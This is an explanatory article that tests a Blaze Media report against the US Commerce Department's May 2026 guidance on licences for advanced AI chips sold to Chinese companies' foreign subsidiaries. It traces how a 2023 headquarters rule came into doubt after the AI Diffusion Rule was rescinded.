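# Did advanced US AI chips reach China? The May 2026 export guidance and the evidence

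## What did Blaze Media report, and which rules is it about?

On 5 June 2026 Blaze News, the news site of the American conservative company Blaze Media, published Zoe Jung's article *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*. The article is about US export controls, which require sellers to get the government's permission before certain goods can go to certain countries or buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips from China. The article relies on a document that the US government had posted five days earlier. Jung takes the document as a sign that a gap in the rules let such chips through.

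Her main claims are these:

- Chinese companies had a loophole. A Chinese technology company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia, and the subsidiary could buy chips that its parent could not.
- The gap followed from a decision of May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration rule of January 2025 that required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. With nothing in its place, Jung writes, the rules on who may buy the chips were "effectively unenforced".
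- Buyers do not have to return the chips they bought in the meantime.
- Blackwell chips, from the American chip designer Nvidia, "may have been flowing freely through the back door", although President Trump had told reporters in November 2025 that the United States does not give them to other people.

Jung also cites unnamed defense analysts who warn that Blackwell chips could become the basis of autonomous weapons. She mentions a separate gap in chip manufacturers' checks on their customers, and a December 2025 deal that allows Nvidia to sell China an older chip, the H200.

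The headline's phrase "in China's hands" could mean that a Chinese company's subsidiary owns the chips and runs them in a data center in Malaysia, that the chips are in China, or that the Chinese military is using them. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and the government document directly concerns only Chinese-owned companies outside China.

### Where the article's information comes from

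The "quietly released government document" is *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May 2026 (the "May 31 guidance"). It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. In five paragraphs, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still need a US license to obtain advanced AI chips. The document contains no sales figures or buyers' names, so Jung needs other evidence that chips actually changed hands.

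For that, Jung cites Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on technology policy under President Biden. McGuire wrote on X on the day of the guidance that "Chinese companies have been buying these chips, very likely at scale." This is an informed judgment rather than a count. Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* quotes another passage, which Jung does not use, where McGuire said it remained to be seen how many shipments had gone out. He also pointed to the guidance as evidence that shipments had happened, because BIS let data centers go on using chips they already had. His statement is therefore only partly independent of the guidance, which Jung presents alongside it.

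Jung quotes Nvidia's reply, as reported by Al Jazeera, that its "sales and vetting process is correct". She leaves out the rest of the sentence, in which Nvidia's spokesperson said the company already treated licenses as necessary for shipments to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia was thus disputing that the guidance changed anything for its own sales. It did not respond to Blaze News.

Al Jazeera credits Reuters with the first report. On 31 May, Reuters journalists Freifeld and Potkin wrote that BIS had posted the guidance after a paper about the loophole circulated in Washington. The unsigned paper, which Reuters saw, included the line "the floodgates have quietly opened". "Quietly" fairly describes a Sunday posting, which Reuters called unusual, but Reuters covered the guidance the same day and a BIS spokesperson commented on it.

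An earlier Reuters version named Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors and AMD's MI350x as products that the loophole might have let through. Both versions described possible sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. Jung's article adds no evidence of shipments to what Reuters had published, but its headline goes further than the Reuters account.

### What an export license is

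BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that determine which goods need an export license, depending on who receives them and where. According to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses*, the EAR cover most American "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military applications) and some goods from abroad. The coverage of foreign goods matters for AI chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

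BIS has a military reason for controlling these chips, though most of them are used for civilian work. *All In*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, summarizes BIS's reasoning that data-center chips above a certain performance can power advanced AI models, which could then be used for unmanned combat systems, battlefield decisions or cyber warfare.

An export license is the government's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise prohibit. The seller applies, describing the goods and the recipient, and BIS decides with other agencies. In its introduction for exporters, BIS says the need for a license depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the use and the user. The requirement can also apply after the goods have left the United States. The EAR cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and a "transfer" within a foreign country,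 so a distributor in Singapore that resells a server to a customer in Malaysia may need a US license.

How much a license requirement restricts sales depends on how BIS reviews the applications. Depending on the buyer, BIS starts from a presumption of approval, decides case by case, or starts from a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule that opened the way to licensed H200 sales in China, kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so for them the license requirement is close to a ban.

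### Controls on places and controls on buyers

The simplest export controls are based on destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and a rule can require a license for every shipment to the countries in a group. BIS keeps the lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and North Korea. Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs administration, is not in D:5, so the chip rules always name it separately.

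Malaysia and Singapore are not in D:5 or any other part of Country Group D. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, the destination controls on advanced AI chips covered only countries in parts of Group D. On their own, those controls would have let a Chinese company build a data center in Malaysia, fill it with American chips and use the computing power from China.

BIS dealt with this in October 2023 by requiring a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the buyer itself is located. This headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), classifies it as an end-user control because it applies to the company rather than to a place.

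The table shows how the two kinds of control fitted together for the most powerful chips between November 2023 and January 2025.

| Buyer | License needed because of the destination? | License needed because of the headquarters? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, data center in Shanghai | Yes | Destination control already applies |
| American company, data center in Shanghai | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, data center in Malaysia | No | No |
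| Chinese company's subsidiary, data center in Malaysia | No | Yes |

The last row is the case at the center of the Blaze article. BIS included a nearly identical example in section 744.23 of the EAR, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025), in which a cloud provider headquartered in China operates outside the country. The section applies to sellers who have "knowledge" of where the goods are going and to whom. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs. The rule is harder to apply when the buyer is a well-disguised front company.

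Jung therefore misdescribes the rules when she writes that they target "where a company is headquartered, not who ultimately owns it". The words "ultimate parent company" extend the test up the chain of ownership, so it covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology company. In 2025, companies were unsure about a separate question, whether the test still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS had moved the test for those chips into the AI Diffusion Rule and then announced that it would not enforce that rule.

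### Which chips the rules cover

Goods that BIS controls individually appear on the Commerce Control List, each under a five-character code. Code 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them. A letter after the code identifies a subgroup. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS divided the chips into a more powerful group, ".a", and a less powerful group, ".b".

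It also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other codes, for products that already had a place elsewhere on the list. For example, an ordinary computer might fall under 4A003, and the same kind of computer with a controlled AI chip inside falls under 4A003.z. A company therefore cannot avoid the chip controls by selling the chip as part of a server. The EAR's term for all these chips and servers is "advanced computing items."

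The line between the groups depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. BIS set out the definition in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because, by industry convention, each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually publish a figure that already includes this doubling, so one can multiply the data sheet's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so without the bit length a manufacturer could change a chip's score by quoting a different precision. If the results still differ between precisions,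 the highest one counts.

A chip belongs to 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8 = 4,800). A chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP. Data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also belong to 3A090.a if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more. 3A090.b covers data-center chips with lower combinations of TPP and performance density.

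Nvidia often advertises a rate that assumes "sparsity", a technique that doubles a chip's nominal speed by skipping part of the work when enough of the numbers are zero. The EAR count only the "dense" rate, without sparsity. Nvidia's *H200 GPU Datasheet* (2024) lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a footnote marks the figure as one with sparsity. The dense rate is half of that, 1,979 trillion, which multiplied by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result.

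Nvidia's October 2025 data sheet lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 9,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. That works out to 4,500 trillion without sparsity and a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia's HGX page lists matching specifications for the eight-chip server. The page also covers the newer Rubin generation, but Nvidia calls those figures preliminary.

| Nvidia chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
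|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| Blackwell chip in the GB200 NVL72 rack | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8.3 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 29 |

Developers need large clusters of such chips to train the most advanced AI models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, which explains the AI Diffusion Rule. They need them because training consists largely of the multiplications and additions that TPP measures. Faster chips shorten training. Nvidia projects that 32,768 B200s would train a large language model three times as fast as the same number of H100s, the H200's predecessor.

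All the chips in the table, including the H200, are far above the threshold. Jung mistakenly calls the H200 "a scaled-down export variant". Nvidia sells it as a standard product, and BIS made commercial availability in the United States a condition of licensing it for China. The description better fits the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Al Jazeera puts the H200 at about six times the H20's power.

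The B200 is nonetheless a considerably stronger chip, with about 2.3 times the H200's TPP. BIS's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a bandwidth of 4,800, while the B200, at 7,700, meets neither.

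## What does the government document say?

The May 31 guidance has five short paragraphs. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the headquarters test. BIS wrote that it was issuing the guidance to "clarify" the requirement, and it did not present any part of the document as a new restriction.

Trade lawyers largely took the same view. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers and industry insiders thought the practical effects could be limited. China's Ministry of Commerce, however, accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the semiconductor supply chain.

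In the second paragraph, BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for ".a" items from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, as part of a worldwide license requirement. BIS described its May 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce that rule's "new compliance requirements".

The guidance responds to questions about whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. BIS wrote in the third paragraph that it had "recently" received these questions, without identifying who had asked, and its reply was "The answer is yes." The questions concerned only ".a" items, and only Chinese-headquartered and similar entities in places where the destination controls had not applied before the AI Diffusion Rule, such as Malaysia and Singapore. There was less reason to ask about ".b" items, because BIS had left the headquarters test for those in section 744.23.

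BIS had promised not to enforce the "new" requirements, but it did not count the headquarters test as new because the test dates from 2023. It concluded that its non-enforcement policy covers ".a" items only when the buyer has neither its headquarters nor an ultimate parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau. After the guidance, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy B200s without risking enforcement of the worldwide requirement, but a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license or one of a few license exceptions.

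The regulation makes no such distinction. BIS cited a paragraph of section 742.6, and eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the government's online edition, gives that paragraph as of 8 June 2026. It required a license to send ".a" items "to or within any destination worldwide", whoever the buyer was. For the most powerful chips, the headquarters test therefore appeared only in BIS's account of which part of the worldwide requirement it would enforce.

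"Worldwide" controls cover every destination except the United States. BIS explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) that they do not apply to shipments into the United States, because the EAR's definitions of "export" and "reexport" exclude them. The guidance therefore refers to destinations outside the United States. It does not restrict a Chinese company's subsidiary from buying chips and using them in Texas, for example.

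On 17 June, BIS answered a follow-up question about whether the guidance covers only items under 3A090.a and 4A090.a or also the related ".z" items. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), it covers every advanced computing item that contains a ".a" chip. BIS gave the example of a ".z" entry under 5A002, a code for equipment with encryption functions. Data centers usually buy AI chips inside servers, and a server with encryption can fall under that code. Without the answer, a seller might have argued that the guidance did not apply to such a server.

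### Does the seller have to know about the Chinese parent?

The 2023 version of the headquarters test applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the buyer had a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS's text of section 744.23 still contains that condition for ".b" items, but the paragraph of section 742.6 that now covers ".a" items does not.

*BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, an analysis by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the license requirement as one of strict liability. On this reading, a seller that ships without a license violates the rule even if it didn't know who the buyer's parent company was.

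The difference matters most when a buyer hides its ownership. Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells B200 servers to a Malaysian company that uses forged papers to show that it is locally owned, when its ultimate parent is a company in Shenzhen. Under the 2023 wording, the distributor has violated the EAR only if it knew about the parent or was aware of a high probability that one existed. If Hogan Lovells is right, the distributor has violated the EAR regardless of what it knew, and its good faith can at most reduce the penalty.

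Baker McKenzie, another international law firm, explains the requirement's origin differently. It calls the guidance a "snapback" to the 2023 license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the firm writes, this effectively restored the earlier control on end users. Baker McKenzie does not discuss whether the knowledge condition also returned, but a seller in the distributor's position could use its account to argue that it did.

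The wording of the guidance supports Hogan Lovells's reading. BIS wrote that the requirement continues to apply under section 742.6, and it did not mention knowledge. BIS's justification is harder to reconcile with strict liability. BIS said it could enforce the requirement because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, but the older requirement applied only to sellers with knowledge. A seller could reasonably object that BIS was enforcing a stricter rule than the one it claimed to preserve.

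Hogan Lovells says strict liability also applies to ".b" items, which seems too broad for sales to countries like Malaysia, because Section 744.23 governs those sales and its knowledge condition still applies. If the firm is right about the ".a" items, an unwitting seller has a defense for a weaker chip but not for a B200.

### What data centers may do with chips they already have

The fourth paragraph of the guidance covers chips already in data centers. "Until further notice from BIS", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced computing items.

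Operators needed this assurance because a rule called General Prohibition Ten extends the consequences of an illegal export to people who handle the goods later. BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* bars anyone from dealing in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Dealing includes buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing the item. No license exception can lift the ban.

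Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia bought Blackwell servers in late 2025 from a seller who believed the sale needed no license. Once BIS confirmed that such sales did need one, the subsidiary could no longer easily claim ignorance, and neither could a contractor who repaired the servers and knew where they came from. Under a strict reading of General Prohibition Ten, the subsidiary would have had to switch the servers off, and would have needed BIS's permission to store or dispose of them.

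Hogan Lovells takes BIS's assurance to imply that operators who carry on as before would not violate General Prohibition Ten. Baker McKenzie is more cautious, heading its discussion "Safe Harbor?" and writing that the clause "seems to provide relief".

The relief covers only four of the activities listed in General Prohibition Ten. BIS left out others, including buying, selling, exporting and financing. An operator can keep its servers running, but it cannot rely on the clause to buy more of them or ship them to China. Baker McKenzie advises operators to recheck their obligations when they take on new clients or add capacity.

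BIS also did not define "bona fide operators". Baker McKenzie thinks the term could cover several kinds of business involved in data centers. It plausibly includes an independent Malaysian company that hosts servers for others. It is less clear whether the term includes a Chinese company's subsidiary that bought chips for its own use, even though the guidance is about that kind of buyer. BIS also gave no timeline for further guidance to operators, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight.

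Blaze Media's statement that buyers do not have to return the chips is therefore correct but incomplete, because BIS attached conditions to its permission to keep using them and could withdraw it. In November 2026, BIS set a deadline for a partly overlapping group. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies had 90 days to get a license to continue doing so.

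Sellers received no comparable assurance. In the last paragraph of the guidance, BIS referred readers to the EAR's instructions for applying for licenses and for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to exporters titled *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, suggests that this reference may signal closer attention to enforcement and that BIS may expect exporters to review past sales. The firm also thinks confusion about the non-enforcement policy could have led companies to break the rules by accident. Crowell & Moring advises companies that find possible violations to consider disclosing them.

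### Headquarters and ownership are different tests

Although the words "ultimate parent company" bring a Chinese technology company's foreign subsidiary under the headquarters test, contrary to what Jung wrote, they do not cover every form of Chinese ownership. The table applies the wording to hypothetical buyers in Malaysia.

| Buyer | Does the headquarters test cover it? |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen | Yes |
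| Subsidiary of a Singapore holding company that is itself a subsidiary of a Beijing company | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in Beijing |
| Malaysian-headquartered company in which a Chinese company holds a 10 percent stake | Probably not, since a small shareholder is not normally a parent |
| Malaysian-headquartered company that Chinese citizens own personally, with no parent company | No |
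| Joint venture that a Chinese and a Malaysian company own in equal shares | Unclear |

The joint venture is a hard case because BIS has not settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. Baker McKenzie notes that the 2023 rule raised this question and that the new guidance leaves it open. The firm sees a hint in the guidance that a company can have several, because BIS refers at one point to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in the countries concerned. This is weak evidence, since the plural may only match "entities". The joint venture needs a license if each half-owner counts as an ultimate parent. If only one company can be the ultimate parent, the answer may depend on which partner controls the venture.

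Elsewhere in the chip rules, BIS refers to ownership directly. Section 744.23 includes a presumption of approval for license applications involving buyers headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless an entity headquartered in Macau, China or another Country Group D:5 country owns a majority of the buyer. This provision affects how BIS reviews an application, not whether the seller has to file one, but it shows that BIS uses different words when it wants to test for majority ownership.

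BIS also had a separate rule for affiliates of companies it restricts by name. BIS (2025) suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025, so it was not in force when the guidance came out. The headquarters test remained in force, and it applies to Chinese companies whether or not BIS has listed them.

Crowell & Moring advises exporters checking a customer's background to trace its "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people or companies at the top of its chain of ownership. This may reveal a parent company in China that the customer did not mention. If it reveals only a Chinese shareholder, the seller still has to work out whether that shareholder is a parent company.

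### Is the guidance evidence that chips got through?

The guidance does not name buyers or give sales figures. BIS did not state in it that chips had reached China, or that any Chinese company's subsidiary had bought them without a license. BIS wrote that the license requirement "continues to apply" and that exporters should "continue to seek" licenses, and it did not admit to a lapse. The guidance also does not cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from someone else's data center, or the checks that foundries make on their customers.

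The claim that the guidance "suggests" something about shipments is therefore an inference. Freifeld and Potkin drew it cautiously, writing that the chips "may have been making their way" to Chinese companies' subsidiaries and that the number was unclear. The inference is based on the fact that BIS thought a clarification was necessary, published it on a Sunday, and included provisions for data centers that already had chips.

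The need for a clarification shows that companies were unsure about the rule. Some may have been selling in the meantime, but companies may equally have been waiting for BIS to tell them whether they needed a license. They also had a recent reason for confusion that was unrelated to any sales. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that BIS's non-enforcement policy could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt think the decision had little practical impact but made exporters more uncertain about what BIS would enforce.

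BIS posted the guidance on a Sunday, which indicates haste. The unsigned paper about the loophole was dated the preceding Friday, so BIS may have been responding to it. If so, BIS took the loophole seriously as a legal or political problem, but that would not confirm the paper's claim that "the floodgates" had opened.

The provision for data centers is better evidence. BIS had little reason to reassure operators unless it thought some of them might have chips that were sold without a required license. McGuire made this argument at the time, and both Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie read the clause as addressing operators who may have obtained such chips. But BIS could have added the clause as a precaution. It had just told the industry that a year of sales might have broken the rules, and it would have wanted to avoid sudden shutdowns whether or not it knew of particular buyers. The clause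 would make sense whether a few hundred chips were involved or hundreds of thousands.

The questions to BIS were about entities outside China, in countries that the earlier destination controls did not cover. If the inference is correct, it supports the conclusion that Chinese companies' subsidiaries obtained advanced chips for data centers in countries like Malaysia, but not that any of those chips went on to China.

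## How did a 2023 restriction come into doubt?

BIS had to confirm the headquarters test in May 2026 because of how it rewrote the chip rules in January 2025. For the most powerful chips, it replaced the test with a broader license requirement that applied to buyers of every nationality. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the broader requirement, but it did not mention the headquarters test.

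The same hypothetical order, placed on four different dates, shows what each change did. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese technology company orders servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its own data center in Malaysia. The server maker knows who the parent company is. Neither the parent nor the subsidiary is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organizations it restricts by name, and the servers are to stay in Malaysia.

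| Date of the order | Did the server maker need a license? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | No | None |
| 2024 | Yes | Headquarters test in section 744.23(a)(3)(i) |
| 13 May 2025 to 31 May 2026 (the "gap period") | Yes on paper, but BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that contained the requirement | Worldwide requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) |
| June 2026 | Yes, and BIS had confirmed that it would enforce the requirement | Section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) |

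### From destinations to headquarters

BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a license to send the chips to China or to certain companies on the Entity List, according to the history in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule. By early 2023 they also covered Macau. BIS had also added controls on some end uses, such as supercomputers, but these applied only if the supercomputer was in China or Macau.

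Nvidia had not yet released Blackwell in early 2023, so the Malaysian subsidiary would have ordered servers with the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. The server maker could have shipped them without a license because Malaysia was not a controlled destination and the parent company's nationality made no difference.

The US government's authority over foreign-made chips had a similar limit. A "foreign direct product" rule extends the EAR to goods made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. In 2022, BIS wrote such a rule for AI chips, but it applied only to goods bound for China or Macau. It did not cover a server that a Taiwanese company assembled from Taiwanese-made chips and sent to Malaysia.

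In October 2023 BIS extended the destination controls to most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 because it feared buyers there would pass chips on to China. For the rest of the world, including close American allies, it added the headquarters test. BIS explained that without the test, Chinese companies could set up cloud services or data servers in other countries and keep training their AI models there.

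BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to match. From 17 November 2023, the rule applied anywhere in the world if the goods were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS noted that the rule applied even if the company was the purchaser or an intermediate recipient rather than the final user, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having a local contractor run the servers.

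The server maker therefore needed a license under section 744.23(a)(3)(i) for an order in 2024. It knew about the parent company, so its sale met the test's knowledge condition. BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. The same would have been true for a data center in Japan or Germany.

Concern about foreign subsidiaries continued after the headquarters test took effect. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. BIS gave no dates or quantities, so the purchases could have been violations of the test or legal sales from before November 2023. Either way, Chinese companies were using this route before the gap period began.

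### How the AI Diffusion Rule absorbed the test

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's earlier rules were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China and other countries of concern. The new rule also covered large clusters of chips in the rest of the world. BIS reasoned that chips could be stolen or diverted from any country, and that a worldwide license requirement would let it track where chips were and who was using them. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced AI models' weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training.

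Requiring a license for every country would have been a heavy burden without exceptions, so BIS divided the world into three groups. Companies from 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally obtain chips in those places without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept a presumption of denial for Country Group D:5 and Macau.

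Malaysia, like most countries, was in the middle group. BIS would presume approval of license applications for each country in this group until the licensed chips reached a limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Companies that BIS had approved in advance as secure operators had separate, larger limits. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 750 B200s, under an exception for small orders.

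The Malaysian subsidiary could not use any of these options. BIS excluded companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China from the exceptions for partners and small orders, and it applied a presumption of denial to their license applications wherever the companies were located.

BIS removed a separate license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries because it had become redundant now that every buyer outside the United States needed a license or an exception for the most powerful chips. In section 744.23, BIS replaced the full list of chips with a list of ".b" items and certain high-speed memory. It put the ".a" items in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the worldwide requirement, which does not mention headquarters.

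BIS kept the headquarters wording for ".a" items in another part of section 742.6, the policy for reviewing license applications. A Chinese parent company therefore still affected how BIS would judge an application, but no longer determined whether the seller had to file one.

The change made little practical difference as long as BIS intended to enforce the worldwide requirement, but it made the restriction on Chinese subsidiaries depend on a much more controversial policy. If BIS had also left ".a" items in section 744.23, the two requirements would have overlapped, but BIS could later have dropped the worldwide requirement and kept the older one.

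### The press release of May 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration abandoned the rule. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who heads BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. It also said that BIS would publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and issue a replacement rule "in the future."

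The administration gave two main reasons. It said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with paperwork. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status." These countries were the middle group, which included Malaysia and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

Neither reason applies to the headquarters test. It was already in force, so it was not a new burden, and it did not rank Malaysia below Japan. Kessler also said the administration would keep American AI technology "out of the hands of our adversaries", and on the same day BIS published a warning about using American chips to train Chinese AI models. BIS therefore probably did not intend to let Chinese subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips freely.

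Kessler nevertheless told enforcement officials not to enforce "the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule", without an exception for any part of it. The press release mentions "new requirements" only when explaining what was wrong with the rule. A year later, the May 31 guidance used a narrower phrase, "new compliance requirements", for what BIS would not enforce. If the original instruction had used that phrase and said that the headquarters test remained in force, there would have been much less to dispute.

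Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary ordered Blackwell servers in late 2025. The server maker's lawyers would first have looked at section 744.23, which had contained the headquarters test since 2023, but the test's list of products no longer included those servers. A requirement in section 742.6 plainly covered them, but the AI Diffusion Rule had added that requirement, and BIS had said it was not enforcing that rule.

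The lawyers could have concluded that the 2023 restriction was still in force, or that BIS had stopped enforcing the only provision that applied to the sale. Crowell & Moring say the trade community was uncertain because the requirement had been moved and BIS had also announced non-enforcement. The correct legal conclusion is disputed.

BIS gave one indication of its view during the gap period. Its January rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register (2026), kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries, which suggests that BIS expected sellers to those subsidiaries to apply for licenses. But the presumption was about how BIS would review applications, and BIS did not explain how it fitted with the non-enforcement policy.

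### Why the weaker chips stayed covered

These events did not raise similar doubt about ".b" items, which were still listed in section 744.23. BIS had never put them under the worldwide requirement, so it still needed the headquarters test to control sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

A company could interpret the press release in two ways, but the headquarters test applied to ".b" items under both. If non-enforcement meant returning to the 2024 rules, section 744.23 covered all advanced computing items. If the amended text still governed, the section covered ".b" items because BIS had kept them on the list. The interpretation did matter for ".a" items, which were on the 2024 list but not the amended one.

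During the gap period, a seller clearly needed a license to supply the Malaysian subsidiary with a ".b" data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000, but it was less clear that BIS would enforce a license requirement for a B200, which has a TPP of 36,000. No one trying to keep computing power from Chinese companies would deliberately make the restriction clearer for the weaker chip, so the difference is best explained as a drafting accident.

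### The replacement that BIS withdrew

A replacement regulation could have cleared up the problem, and BIS put one on the government's agenda of planned rules in 2025. In the entry, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. This was narrower than the press release, which had announced a rescission of the rule without qualification, and it left open whether BIS would keep the provision that now covered Chinese subsidiaries.

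The planned regulation was titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, calls for exporting American chips, models and software to allied countries while strengthening enforcement against diversion. A replacement based on the plan would have had to make sales easier for most of the world but not for Chinese companies' subsidiaries, which is roughly what the headquarters test had done since 2023.

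On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews major regulations before publication. BIS withdrew the rule on 13 March. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, said it did not know why but expected BIS to submit a revised version soon. The government does not normally publish rules at this stage, so it is not known whether the draft would have put ".a" items back under section 744.23.

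The withdrawal left the press release as the main public statement of the policy. BIS still planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule formally by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, but it had not done so by mid-year. Throughout the gap period, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce.

### The Government Accountability Office decision

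Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged this arrangement on 19 November 2025 by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release was subject to the Congressional Review Act. Under this 1996 law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

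GAO asked the Commerce Department for its legal views and received them in January 2026. It published its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935), on 12 May 2026. GAO reached different conclusions about the planned rescission and the policy of non-enforcement.

The web version of the Commerce Department's press release said the department had "announced" a rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, while a PDF version said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished. GAO agreed that there was no final action yet for Congress to review.

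The non-enforcement policy, in contrast, was already in operation. The law defines a rule as an agency statement with future effect that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy. GAO found that the announcement met this definition because it set out for every company subject to the AI Diffusion Rule how BIS would act from then on.

One of Commerce's two main objections was that the press release was not a final decision. It relied on a court test for when a company may sue an agency. GAO replied that the test concerns access to the courts, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress. In any case, BIS had given its officials a definite instruction.

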